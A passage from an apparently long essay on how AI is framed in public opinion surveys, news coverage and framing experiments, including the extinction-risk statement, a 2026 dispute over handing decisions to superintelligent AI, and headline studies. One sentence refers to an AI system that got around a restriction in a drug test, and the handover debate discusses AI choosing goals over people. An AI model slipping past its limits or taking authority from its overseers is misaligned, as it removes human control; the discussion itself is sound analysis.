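Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend and the smarter weapons, which Cave and colleagues had classed as hopes, worried more people than they excited. The researchers concluded that many respondents had reacted to the scenario itself rather than its cheerful wording. That is plausible for the perfect friend, because some people wrote elsewhere in the survey that they feared machines would replace humans. Powerful weapons, however, frighten many people whoever owns them, so respondents may not have been thinking of a machine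 revolt.

The survey is less informative about ambivalence, because it put concern and excitement on a single scale. The 58 percent who gave ease a score between 4 and 7 may have been torn or indifferent. Cave and colleagues noted that the two stories in each pair were about equally well known, but the totals don't show whether the same people knew both. They also acknowledged a mistake in the wording of the obsolescence story, which mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs. The 51 percent who were concerned about it were therefore not necessarily worried about work.

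When 622 people described AI in writing as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, and 36 wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Almost 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One explained that "our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence", which expresses more distrust of AI's makers than fear of AI itself. The survey took place several years before ChatGPT, when few people could have talked to an AI anything like the perfect friend. The stories also came from English-speaking Western culture. Cave and colleagues cited evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend.

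### How researchers and companies took up the stories

Researchers and companies themselves now tell both kinds of story about AI. In a 2014 newspaper article that the Royal Society quoted, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that nobody could predict what AI might help humanity achieve, but that an end to war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. In 2023, Russell signed the Statement on AI Risk, which called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority.

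On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies as signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but not Meta's leaders.

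The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no measures, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Executives of major AI companies endorsed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), no executives of those companies had supported an open letter two months earlier that asked for a six-month pause in AI development.

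The companies also make large promises, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI, described as ranging from curing cancer to ending global poverty (quoted in Baker). They can consistently promise this and warn of extinction, since a technology powerful enough to do the one might be powerful enough to cause the other. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that an old Anthropic slide, made public during a lawsuit, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase combines the hope for a benevolent superior being with the need to keep it locked up.

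### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Mills's article, published on the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, set off a public argument about whether people should ever voluntarily give up power to AI. She reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Her sources were unnamed, and it is hard to tell how widespread the belief was because the article first calls it common inside Anthropic but later attributes it only to some employees.

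Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that if it can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting that people make the decisions will lead to more deaths. They compare this with driverless cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. But a passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go. The comparison supports letting AI carry out tasks that people have set, and it doesn't obviously support letting AI choose the goals.

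Amodei's earlier remarks covered both kinds of decision. In February 2026 he said that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, which is close to the car example. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Those systems would help decide what people deserve, although he added that their judgements could be derived from human values. Mills also quoted him as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

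Leaders of rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, objected to a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", a comparison that suggests people will live comfortably but decide very little.

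Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that Axios had blurred the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the subject. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026).

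In public, all of these companies' leaders except Musk said humans should stay in charge. They could still disagree about where a task ends and government begins, and Amodei's distinction doesn't settle that. An AI system that allocates hospital beds is completing a task, but if it uses its own standard for who should be treated first, it is also making a political decision.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

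Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Brian Merchant, a columnist quoted in the Los Angeles Times report on the 2023 statement, had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power helps an executive like Altman market it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the campaign might instead be connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then got a say when lawmakers wrote it.

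Merchant's argument depends on fear attracting more business than it drives away. A warning that a product might outwit humanity implies that it is very capable, which could appeal to investors and corporate customers. But neither writer offered sales figures, and Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it would fuel a backlash. Both effects are possible, since the same warning may attract customers and turn voters against the company.

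Reassurance can also be marketing. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control without changing their products. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public a week before his reply, and the price fell below its initial level on the day he replied, so he too had a commercial reason to calm people. If both alarm and reassurance can serve a company, a statement's benefit to the business is weak evidence of whether the speaker believes it.

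How plausible Kantrowitz's suspicion is depends on which rules the companies ask for. Expensive licences or tests could protect big companies, because small competitors would struggle to pay for them. Halting development of more powerful systems would hurt the leading companies most, unless it also stopped competitors from catching up. The 2023 statement proposed no particular rule, so it is weak evidence either way. In September 2026, Altman and Musk called for slower development, and Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, accused them of having "leveraged all the fear". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. Since the companies disagree about the policy, they can hardly all be using fear to obtain it, though some may be.

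Many of the people who warn about extinction have no AI product to sell, including the professors of pandemics and nuclear technology who signed the statement. Others have given up jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Futrelle (2026) reported in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, one researcher from Anthropic and another from Google DeepMind left to join METR, an AI safety organisation. The theory that these warnings are marketing explains such cases badly, although academics and nonprofit groups do have other interests, such as funding and attention.

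Giving up a good job is evidence of sincerity, which Mayer and colleagues would count as part of integrity, but it is much weaker evidence of ability. Bode wrote that the researchers lacked the experience and credentials to predict human extinction, and that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. This objection has less force against Hinton and Bengio, who helped to create the technology, though expertise in building AI doesn't automatically extend to forecasting what society will do with it. Whether extinction is a real danger depends on the arguments and evidence, so a company may be right even if it profits from the warning.

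### What the two extremes leave out

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and sociology. The interviews, held in the summer of 2020, covered the stories people usually tell about AI and the ones they don't. The scholars described the hopeful stories as too optimistic or as crediting AI with magical powers. They said that in the frightening ones, AI takes over the world or threatens people's jobs and safety. They blamed the media, science fiction and big technology companies for the exaggeration.

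Several of them wanted more stories about ordinary uses. One mentioned factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where AI makes slight improvements that stories seldom cover. More than half wanted to hear about AI in art and music. Many also wanted stories about unfair treatment, such as how facial recognition could bring even more police attention to the communities that police already stop and search most often. A balanced set of stories would therefore include present harms as well as modest benefits.

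The scholars also noticed that science fiction often leaves out the people who design and operate the machines. This makes the conflict look like one between humanity and machines, and audiences can easily forget that someone chose what the system should do. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer puts the mission above the lives of the crew, which one participant described as a mistake in the software's specification. Seen that way, the film is about bad engineering, and an audience might blame the engineers as well as the computer.

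People also want different things from AI. One participant with very poor eyesight was looking forward to driverless cars, while their partner hated the idea. Another participant asked who "we" includes when people ask what "we" want, since the people who develop a technology are seldom those whose lives it disrupts most.

Chubb and colleagues did not analyse the stories themselves, so their interviews show what these scholars believed about them. The scholars' idea of a realistic story has also dated. Almost all of them thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, but Mills reported that by November 2026 breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that it was imminent. The scholars' point about everyday uses does not depend on whether superintelligence is imminent. One participant expected many stories about AI to be boring, and Chubb and colleagues thought this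 helped explain why such stories are missing, since less sensational stories attract less attention and advertising money.

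## How news coverage selects and frames AI

Researchers can use content analysis to check impressions of AI news, such as those of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed. They collect articles and code each one, by hand or with software, for features such as subject, tone or frame. Their results cover most of the steps by which an event becomes a framed story. An editor decides to cover the event, a reporter chooses whom to quote, somebody writes a headline and picks a picture, and the finished article suggests a moral.

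### Events, sources, headlines and pictures

Much AI news focuses on companies. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports on a study of British coverage in 2018, led by J. Scott Brennen. Industry dominated the coverage, and journalists often presented AI products as solutions to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, rarely asking whether something else would work better. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found a similar emphasis. A third of the articles were about strategy and positioning, and more than half were about either that or technology and development. A few firms get most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, an analysis by the media-monitoring company CARMA of 12,000 articles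 from 2025, found that OpenAI had 22 percent of company-level AI coverage and Anthropic had 4 percent.

Product launches are convenient to cover because they come with a date, a spokesperson and a press release, while harms often lack all three. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Such investigations cost far more than reporting a launch, which may be one reason newsrooms run fewer of them.

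The tone of an article about AI seems to depend partly on whom the reporter quotes. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three major American dailies and found their coverage generally cautious, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when they quoted only the developers or vendors of the tools being discussed. The quotations may not cause the positive tone, though, since a reporter writing a short, cheerful product notice may call only the vendor.

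A headline can frame a story before anyone reads it. In the earlier example of the AI system that found a drug and got around a restriction, "AI finds promising drug for rare disease" and "AI slips past its limits in drug test" would both be accurate. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of AI headlines around the world, most of which were neutral. Negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and made up about 24 percent of the total in the richer countries of the Global North. But *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines on all subjects in popular American outlets became steadily more negative between 2000 and 2019, with more anger, fear and sadness. A negative headline about AI may therefore partly reflect how news outlets now write headlines in general.

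There is less evidence about the choice of pictures than about any other step in AI coverage. Critics of this coverage often mention stills from *The Terminator*, but the large content analyses cover only text, so they would not capture a picture of a red-eyed robot above a calm article about tax software.

### The moral of the story

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to identify the lesson a reader would take from each article. They collected 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison.

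Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to a few keywords. They also rated each article as positive, neutral or negative. Piper and Pearman then grouped some keywords, such as "risk", "privacy" and "responsibility", under caution, and others, such as "progress", "efficiency" and "growth", under innovation.

The morals of North American articles about AI were more often about scepticism, exploitation, greed and bias, while those of articles from other regions were more often about development, prosperity and cooperation. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. About 33 percent of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions.

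Piper and Pearman favoured the explanation that North American news is negative about most things, rather than about AI in particular. The comparison articles from North America were even more negative than the AI articles, at about 41 percent. When the researchers adjusted for sentiment, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

Adjusting for sentiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to explain. If a hospital chatbot leaks patients' records, for example, the moral will be about protecting privacy, and the article will be negative because of the leak, whatever the newspaper's habits. The comparison articles avoid this problem but have another. According to the printed instructions, the language models were asked how the story represents AI, which is an odd question about an article that mentions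 AI only in passing. The 41 percent may therefore be less informative about North American news in general than Piper and Pearman assumed.

Their keyword lists also affect the result. "Trust" and "transparency" count as caution, so an article praising a hospital for earning its patients' trust in AI could be classed as a warning. Human raters judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings had only low or moderate overlap.

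North American articles were most negative about AI where politics was involved, followed by fields such as media, entertainment and law. They were more positive about healthcare and finance. Americans' expectations are similar at least for medicine, the only area in the Annenberg survey where optimists outnumbered pessimists.

### Which harms get the most coverage

Allaham and colleagues studied only harms. They gathered English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find 12,385 that reported at least one negative effect of AI. The model summarised these effects and sorted them into seven categories. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned the four most covered kinds of harm. An article can appear in more than one column.

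| Country | Economic, social and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

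Economic, social and environmental harms, including inequality and job losses, received the most coverage only in South Africa and the United States. Outlets in the other four countries gave more coverage to malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. American outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles, so any ranking for the whole sample mostly reflects American priorities. The researchers could retrieve only articles that were free to read, whereas Piper and Pearman's North American articles all came from four large newspapers that charge for access, so the two studies cover different parts of the press.

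Outlets can cover the same kind of AI harm but warn about opposite threats. In the United States, malicious use appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 percent from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government might use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning outlets warned that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories. In Entman's terms, the outlets defined roughly the same problem but attributed it to different causes and presumably favored different remedies. When covering failures of AI safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about flimsy safeguards in chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote about loss of control and human extinction.

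Existential risk got little coverage in this period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier study covering 27 countries, found it in 7.2 percent of 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI. Societal harms such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 percent of these articles, and legal and rights-related harms in 32.9 percent. Existential risk appeared in less than 3 percent of the full set of 42,853 AI-related articles, which included those that reported no harm.

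That figure is approximate because GPT-4o's labels often differed from the human coders' labels, which is also why the researchers reported only six of their twelve categories. But even a large error would leave immediate harms far ahead. The data end in October 2024, almost two years before American television news took up extinction in September 2026.

### How coverage has changed

The longest record of AI coverage comes from a single newspaper, the *New York Times*. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) extracted mentions of AI from 30 years of its articles and paid online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each one was and to mark specific hopes and concerns. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worry about losing control of AI and hope for its use in healthcare both grew in the later years.

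*From Skynet to Siri* (2018) found the same mixture of salvation and destruction in a small sample of coverage from three newspapers and a cable news network. The two most common frames were social progress and inventions that escape human control, as in the stories of Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster. Most of the coverage was positive.

ChatGPT's release changed news coverage of AI differently in different places. In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) studied 1,466 articles with AI in the headline from six Chilean outlets, divided into those published before the start of 2023 and those published after. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and treated each group as a frame. They then counted words associated with eight emotions in the main topics.

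Before ChatGPT's release, Chilean articles combined respect for what AI could do with concern about jobs, governance and human identity, and they often mentioned global corporations and state institutions. Afterwards, they dealt more with people using AI, especially in universities and cultural organisations, and mostly in positive terms. The range of subjects also narrowed, and 77 percent of the later articles fell into two topics. In their review of earlier research, Bucchi and colleagues describe the opposite trend in the Global North, where positive sentiment declined and attention to risk increased after the release.

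The same product was available in both places while news coverage moved in opposite directions, which suggests that local concerns and journalistic habits strongly influenced the framing. The Chilean comparison is uneven, however, because about 69 percent of the articles come from the last two years, while the earlier ones are spread over a decade or two. Some of the change may have begun before ChatGPT.

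### What people argue about when they frame AI

Counting words can show that a subject is common, but it reveals little about how people argue over it. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used both text analysis and interviews in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They also held 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI, in 2021 and 2023.

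Anthis and colleagues used software that placed words occurring in similar contexts close together and then looked for clusters. One cluster from the newspapers, which they labelled "Job Replacement", included "machines", "replace" and "displacing". Other labels included "Dystopia", "Vacuums" and "Misinformation". The researchers call these clusters atomic frames and describe them as building blocks. For example, an entrepreneur might combine talk of AI chips with talk of a new industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with fear of uncontrolled AI. Most of the clusters are closer to what Entman would have called topics, since a set of words about vacuum cleaners, for instance, contains no problem, cause or remedy.

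They identified three disputes in the texts and interviews. One is over whether AI should follow rules that human experts write or learn from huge amounts of data. Supporters of learning from data pointed to the rapid progress it had made possible. One manager objected that such systems only find correlations, and recalled how prediction models had failed when COVID-19 changed people's behaviour. The dispute also bears on who or what is to blame for bias in AI. Interviewees most often attributed bias to the data, though one developer said that he and his colleagues could not use that as an excuse.

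People also disagree about whether AI has a mind, and whether it is a tool or something like a coworker. By the philosopher Annette Baier's test of trust, someone who sees a chatbot as a coworker may feel betrayed when it gives false information, while someone who sees it as a tool will only be disappointed. Many interviewees were torn. One said of her first long exchange with a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

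The dispute over morality is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. On this question, the interviewees usually stressed either the benefits or the risks, while many survey respondents expect both. The difference may arise because people sound more one-sided when they argue for a policy than when they rate risks and benefits separately, or because the interviewees were AI professionals recruited through LinkedIn, not a sample of the public.

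Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a frame can backfire. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate AI strictly. If people repeat only the first claim, it may excite investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down to prevent extinction, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure whether any frame changed what people did.

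### Whether the news is biased against AI

People who work in technology often complain that the news is relentlessly negative about AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, contrasted this complaint with research that found coverage to be generally positive and led by industry. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argued that sensational technology stories are cheap to produce and attract readers. In September 2026, Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, and the conservative media critic Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, both claimed that alarming coverage served the AI industry.

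In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the complaint that news coverage is negatively biased against AI and found no support for it. Later results are mixed. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that CARMA rated most coverage in 2025 as optimistic. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports that fear passed excitement for the first time in the company's figures for the third quarter of 2026.

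| Reported by | Coverage studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive Institute | Danish business media, 2025 | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |
| Marketing-Interactive | 500 leading outlets worldwide, 2025 | 57% optimistic |
| Piper and Pearman | Four North American newspapers, 2022–2024 | 33% negative |
| Doglu | 3,481 articles, July–September 2026 | 38% fear, 32% excitement |

Much of the disagreement about how positive AI coverage is comes from which articles researchers choose to study. Business journalists write about AI as an investment, and in Denmark the trade press was more positive than other media. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that articles about AI in medical diagnosis were mostly positive, far more so than articles about AI in general, and that very few discussed ethical or legal problems. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*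 (Yi and colleagues, 2023) compared 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, apparently because they worried more that it would magnify social biases.

The period studied matters for similar reasons. Garvey and Maskal published their study more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, while Doglu's figures include the extinction coverage of September 2026. Even the two CARMA results can't be used to measure exactly how much coverage changed, because an article can be optimistic about AI without expressing excitement.

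Researchers also measure tone in different ways. Yi and colleagues used a score that subtracts negative emotion words from positive ones, according to *How certain media talk about AI* (2023). Simple word counts are easy to apply to thousands of articles, but they can score good news as negative. In the headline "AI spots deadly cancer earlier", many such tools would count "deadly" and "cancer" as negative. A language model or a human coder would probably call the headline positive, though coders have to decide whether they are judging the event, the article or its portrayal of AI.

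Researchers can also reach different conclusions depending on how they count neutral articles. If 60 of 100 headlines are neutral, 24 negative and 16 positive, one researcher can correctly report that 76 percent are not negative, and another that 60 percent of the headlines with any slant are negative. Tone scores also miss frames that are neither hopeful nor fearful. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. An article like that could count as neutral and still leave readers feeling that they have no say.

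None of these measures is enough to establish bias, which requires a standard to compare the coverage with. If AI caused a great deal of harm, accurate reporting would be negative. Piper and Pearman did compare AI articles with other articles from the same newspapers, and found that North American papers were not especially negative about AI. The available evidence gives little support to the claim that coverage was generally biased against AI up to 2024, although some outlets and subjects were clearly negative. The 2026 figures are too few, and too dependent on one company's method, to show whether that has changed permanently.

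### Coverage and belief

Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a proxy for public opinion because no other set of articles went back so far. That is understandable for years without good polls, but content analysis measures what journalists published, not what people believed. It usually gives an article read by millions the same weight as one that hardly anyone read. Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers.

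Polls don't always match the tone of the news. CARMA classed 57 percent of coverage worldwide as optimistic in 2025, yet in June of that year half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Although the two figures cover different populations, they are a reason not to infer public opinion from the tone of coverage. In Chile, however, surveys found growing optimism about AI as press coverage became more positive. Journalists may have persuaded their readers, or they may have been writing for readers who had already tried ChatGPT and liked it.

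Researchers have studied attitudes to AI far more often than news coverage of it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and only 3.2 percent analysed news media. Survey experiments can test whether a frame changes anyone's mind.

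## What framing experiments have found

The largest set of experiments on AI headlines, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), compared stories about extinction with stories about immediate harms and benefits. The researchers randomly assigned 10,800 people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read about present dangers such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

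The researchers ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants from Prolific, an opt-in online panel, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose one afterwards to fit the results.

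In Study 1, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes on a five-point scale, but they were asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity, and in Study 2 they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three measures.

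In Study 1, extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change their answers. In Study 3, the effect was nearly the same on the five-point scale but weaker on a ten-point scale.

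| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
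| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would probably pass that threshold by luck, so the researchers made each test stricter by adjusting the P values. The effect on the ten-point capability scale had a P value of 0.04 before the adjustment and 0.25 after.

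If extinction headlines drew concern away from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates showed a rise, although only one rise remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh, from Study 2, showed a fall of 0.42 points, about 5 percent of the scale's range, which narrowly missed the significance threshold. In the same study, readers of the extinction headlines rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, so even there the evidence of distraction was mixed.

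Study 3 didn't find the same fall in perceived impact. It was larger and measured the outcome better, because each participant rated every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. Calculating back from its P value gives a likely range for the true effect, from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A handful of headlines is therefore unlikely to distract readers much from immediate harms, but these experiments can't rule out a small effect.

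Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential harms would be catastrophic for humanity. Some may have given lower impact ratings to events they didn't expect to happen, even though they were asked to suppose that the events occurred.

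### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Critics have long argued that fear of a future catastrophe distracts from the damage AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis and trace it to worries from before ChatGPT that misguided fears would divert resources. The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept), Lennard (2026) argued that it hardly mattered whether the executives believed their warnings, because talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and the use of AI in classrooms.

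Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argued that the industry hypes the threat of an apocalypse to misdirect both opposition and regulation. Bode argued that the press's obsession with doomsday overshadowed what he considered a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer work in the public interest.

These are mostly claims about executives, lawmakers and newsrooms, whereas Hoes and Gilardi tested readers. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software on the same day, but a newspaper with room for one AI story on its front page has to choose, as does a parliamentary committee with one day for hearings or a foundation with a fixed grant budget. Extinction could therefore crowd out other harms in these institutions even if readers still cared about both.

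Testing those versions would require other data, such as counts of articles, hearings and grants before and after a burst of extinction talk. Allaham and colleagues provide a partial answer for newspapers. They found existential risk in less than 3 percent of AI-related articles up to October 2024, too little to displace much other coverage, but their data don't show what happened later. Lennard's point about timing is also hard to test, because executives who wanted to change the subject would speak up when public opposition grew, but executives newly alarmed by their own systems might speak up at the same time.

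Separate ratings are a lenient test of whether extinction narratives distract readers, because a participant can give every harm a high score. Coleman and colleagues found that people gave extinction a much lower priority when they had to rank it against other issues. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in their first two studies, but they used the ratings to test their hypothesis. Their title claims that these narratives "do not distract", which is more than their evidence supports. They showed that a few extinction headlines did not consistently reduce people's stated concern about immediate harms.

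### Opinions of the article and opinions of the technology

An experiment can seem to show a powerful framing effect when it has mainly measured what people thought of the text. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) measured both people's opinions of the text and their views of its subject, collaborative robots that share a workspace with people in factories. The 1,151 participants came from a German online panel and resembled the country's working population in age and gender. Each read one of six short newspaper articles, which presented the robots positively or negatively and dealt with workers' safety, autonomy or jobs.

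Participants first rated the article on scales such as frightening to reassuring and neutral to biased, then rated collaborative robots in general. Brauner and colleagues measured the frame's effect on each set of ratings with Pillai's trace. Because there were only two frames, this statistic gives the share of variation explained by the frame, in the combination of ratings that best separates the two groups. The frame explained 38 percent of this variation for opinions of the article and 5 percent for opinions of the robots. Readers easily noticed that an article was gloomy, but other factors explained most of the variation in their opinions of robots.

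On scales from 0 to 100, people who had read a positive article rated the robots' safety at 61.4 on average, compared with 55.8 among those who had read a negative one. The average ratings were 64.8 and 62.8 for benefits, and 60.0 and 56.8 for overall value. The gap in perceived safety is about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap in benefits is about a tenth.

One safety article reported that robots could cut severe injuries by 30 percent, and its counterpart reported that they could raise them by 30 percent. By Scheufele and Tewksbury's stricter standard, the experiment therefore tested conflicting information as well as framing. Even opposite claims about injuries and jobs moved opinions of the robots only slightly.

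Brauner and colleagues also studied how readers combined risks and benefits into an overall judgement. They concluded that readers of positive articles simply added the two, while for readers of negative articles a high risk was often a "dealbreaker" that benefits could not offset. Their own figures cast doubt on this. Average scores on their "perceived risks" scale were higher after the positive articles, and in their regression for the whole sample, higher scores went with a higher value for the robots. Both results make sense only if the scale measures safety. The interaction they found would then mean that benefits add less value when robots already seem safe and more when they seem dangerous, which is roughly the opposite of a dealbreaker.

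### Risk texts and willingness to use AI

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, found larger effects with texts about generative AI, which produces text or images. They asked 984 Chinese internet users to rate their attitude to using tools such as DeepSeek from 1 to 9. Three groups first read a paragraph about risks, and a control group read nothing.

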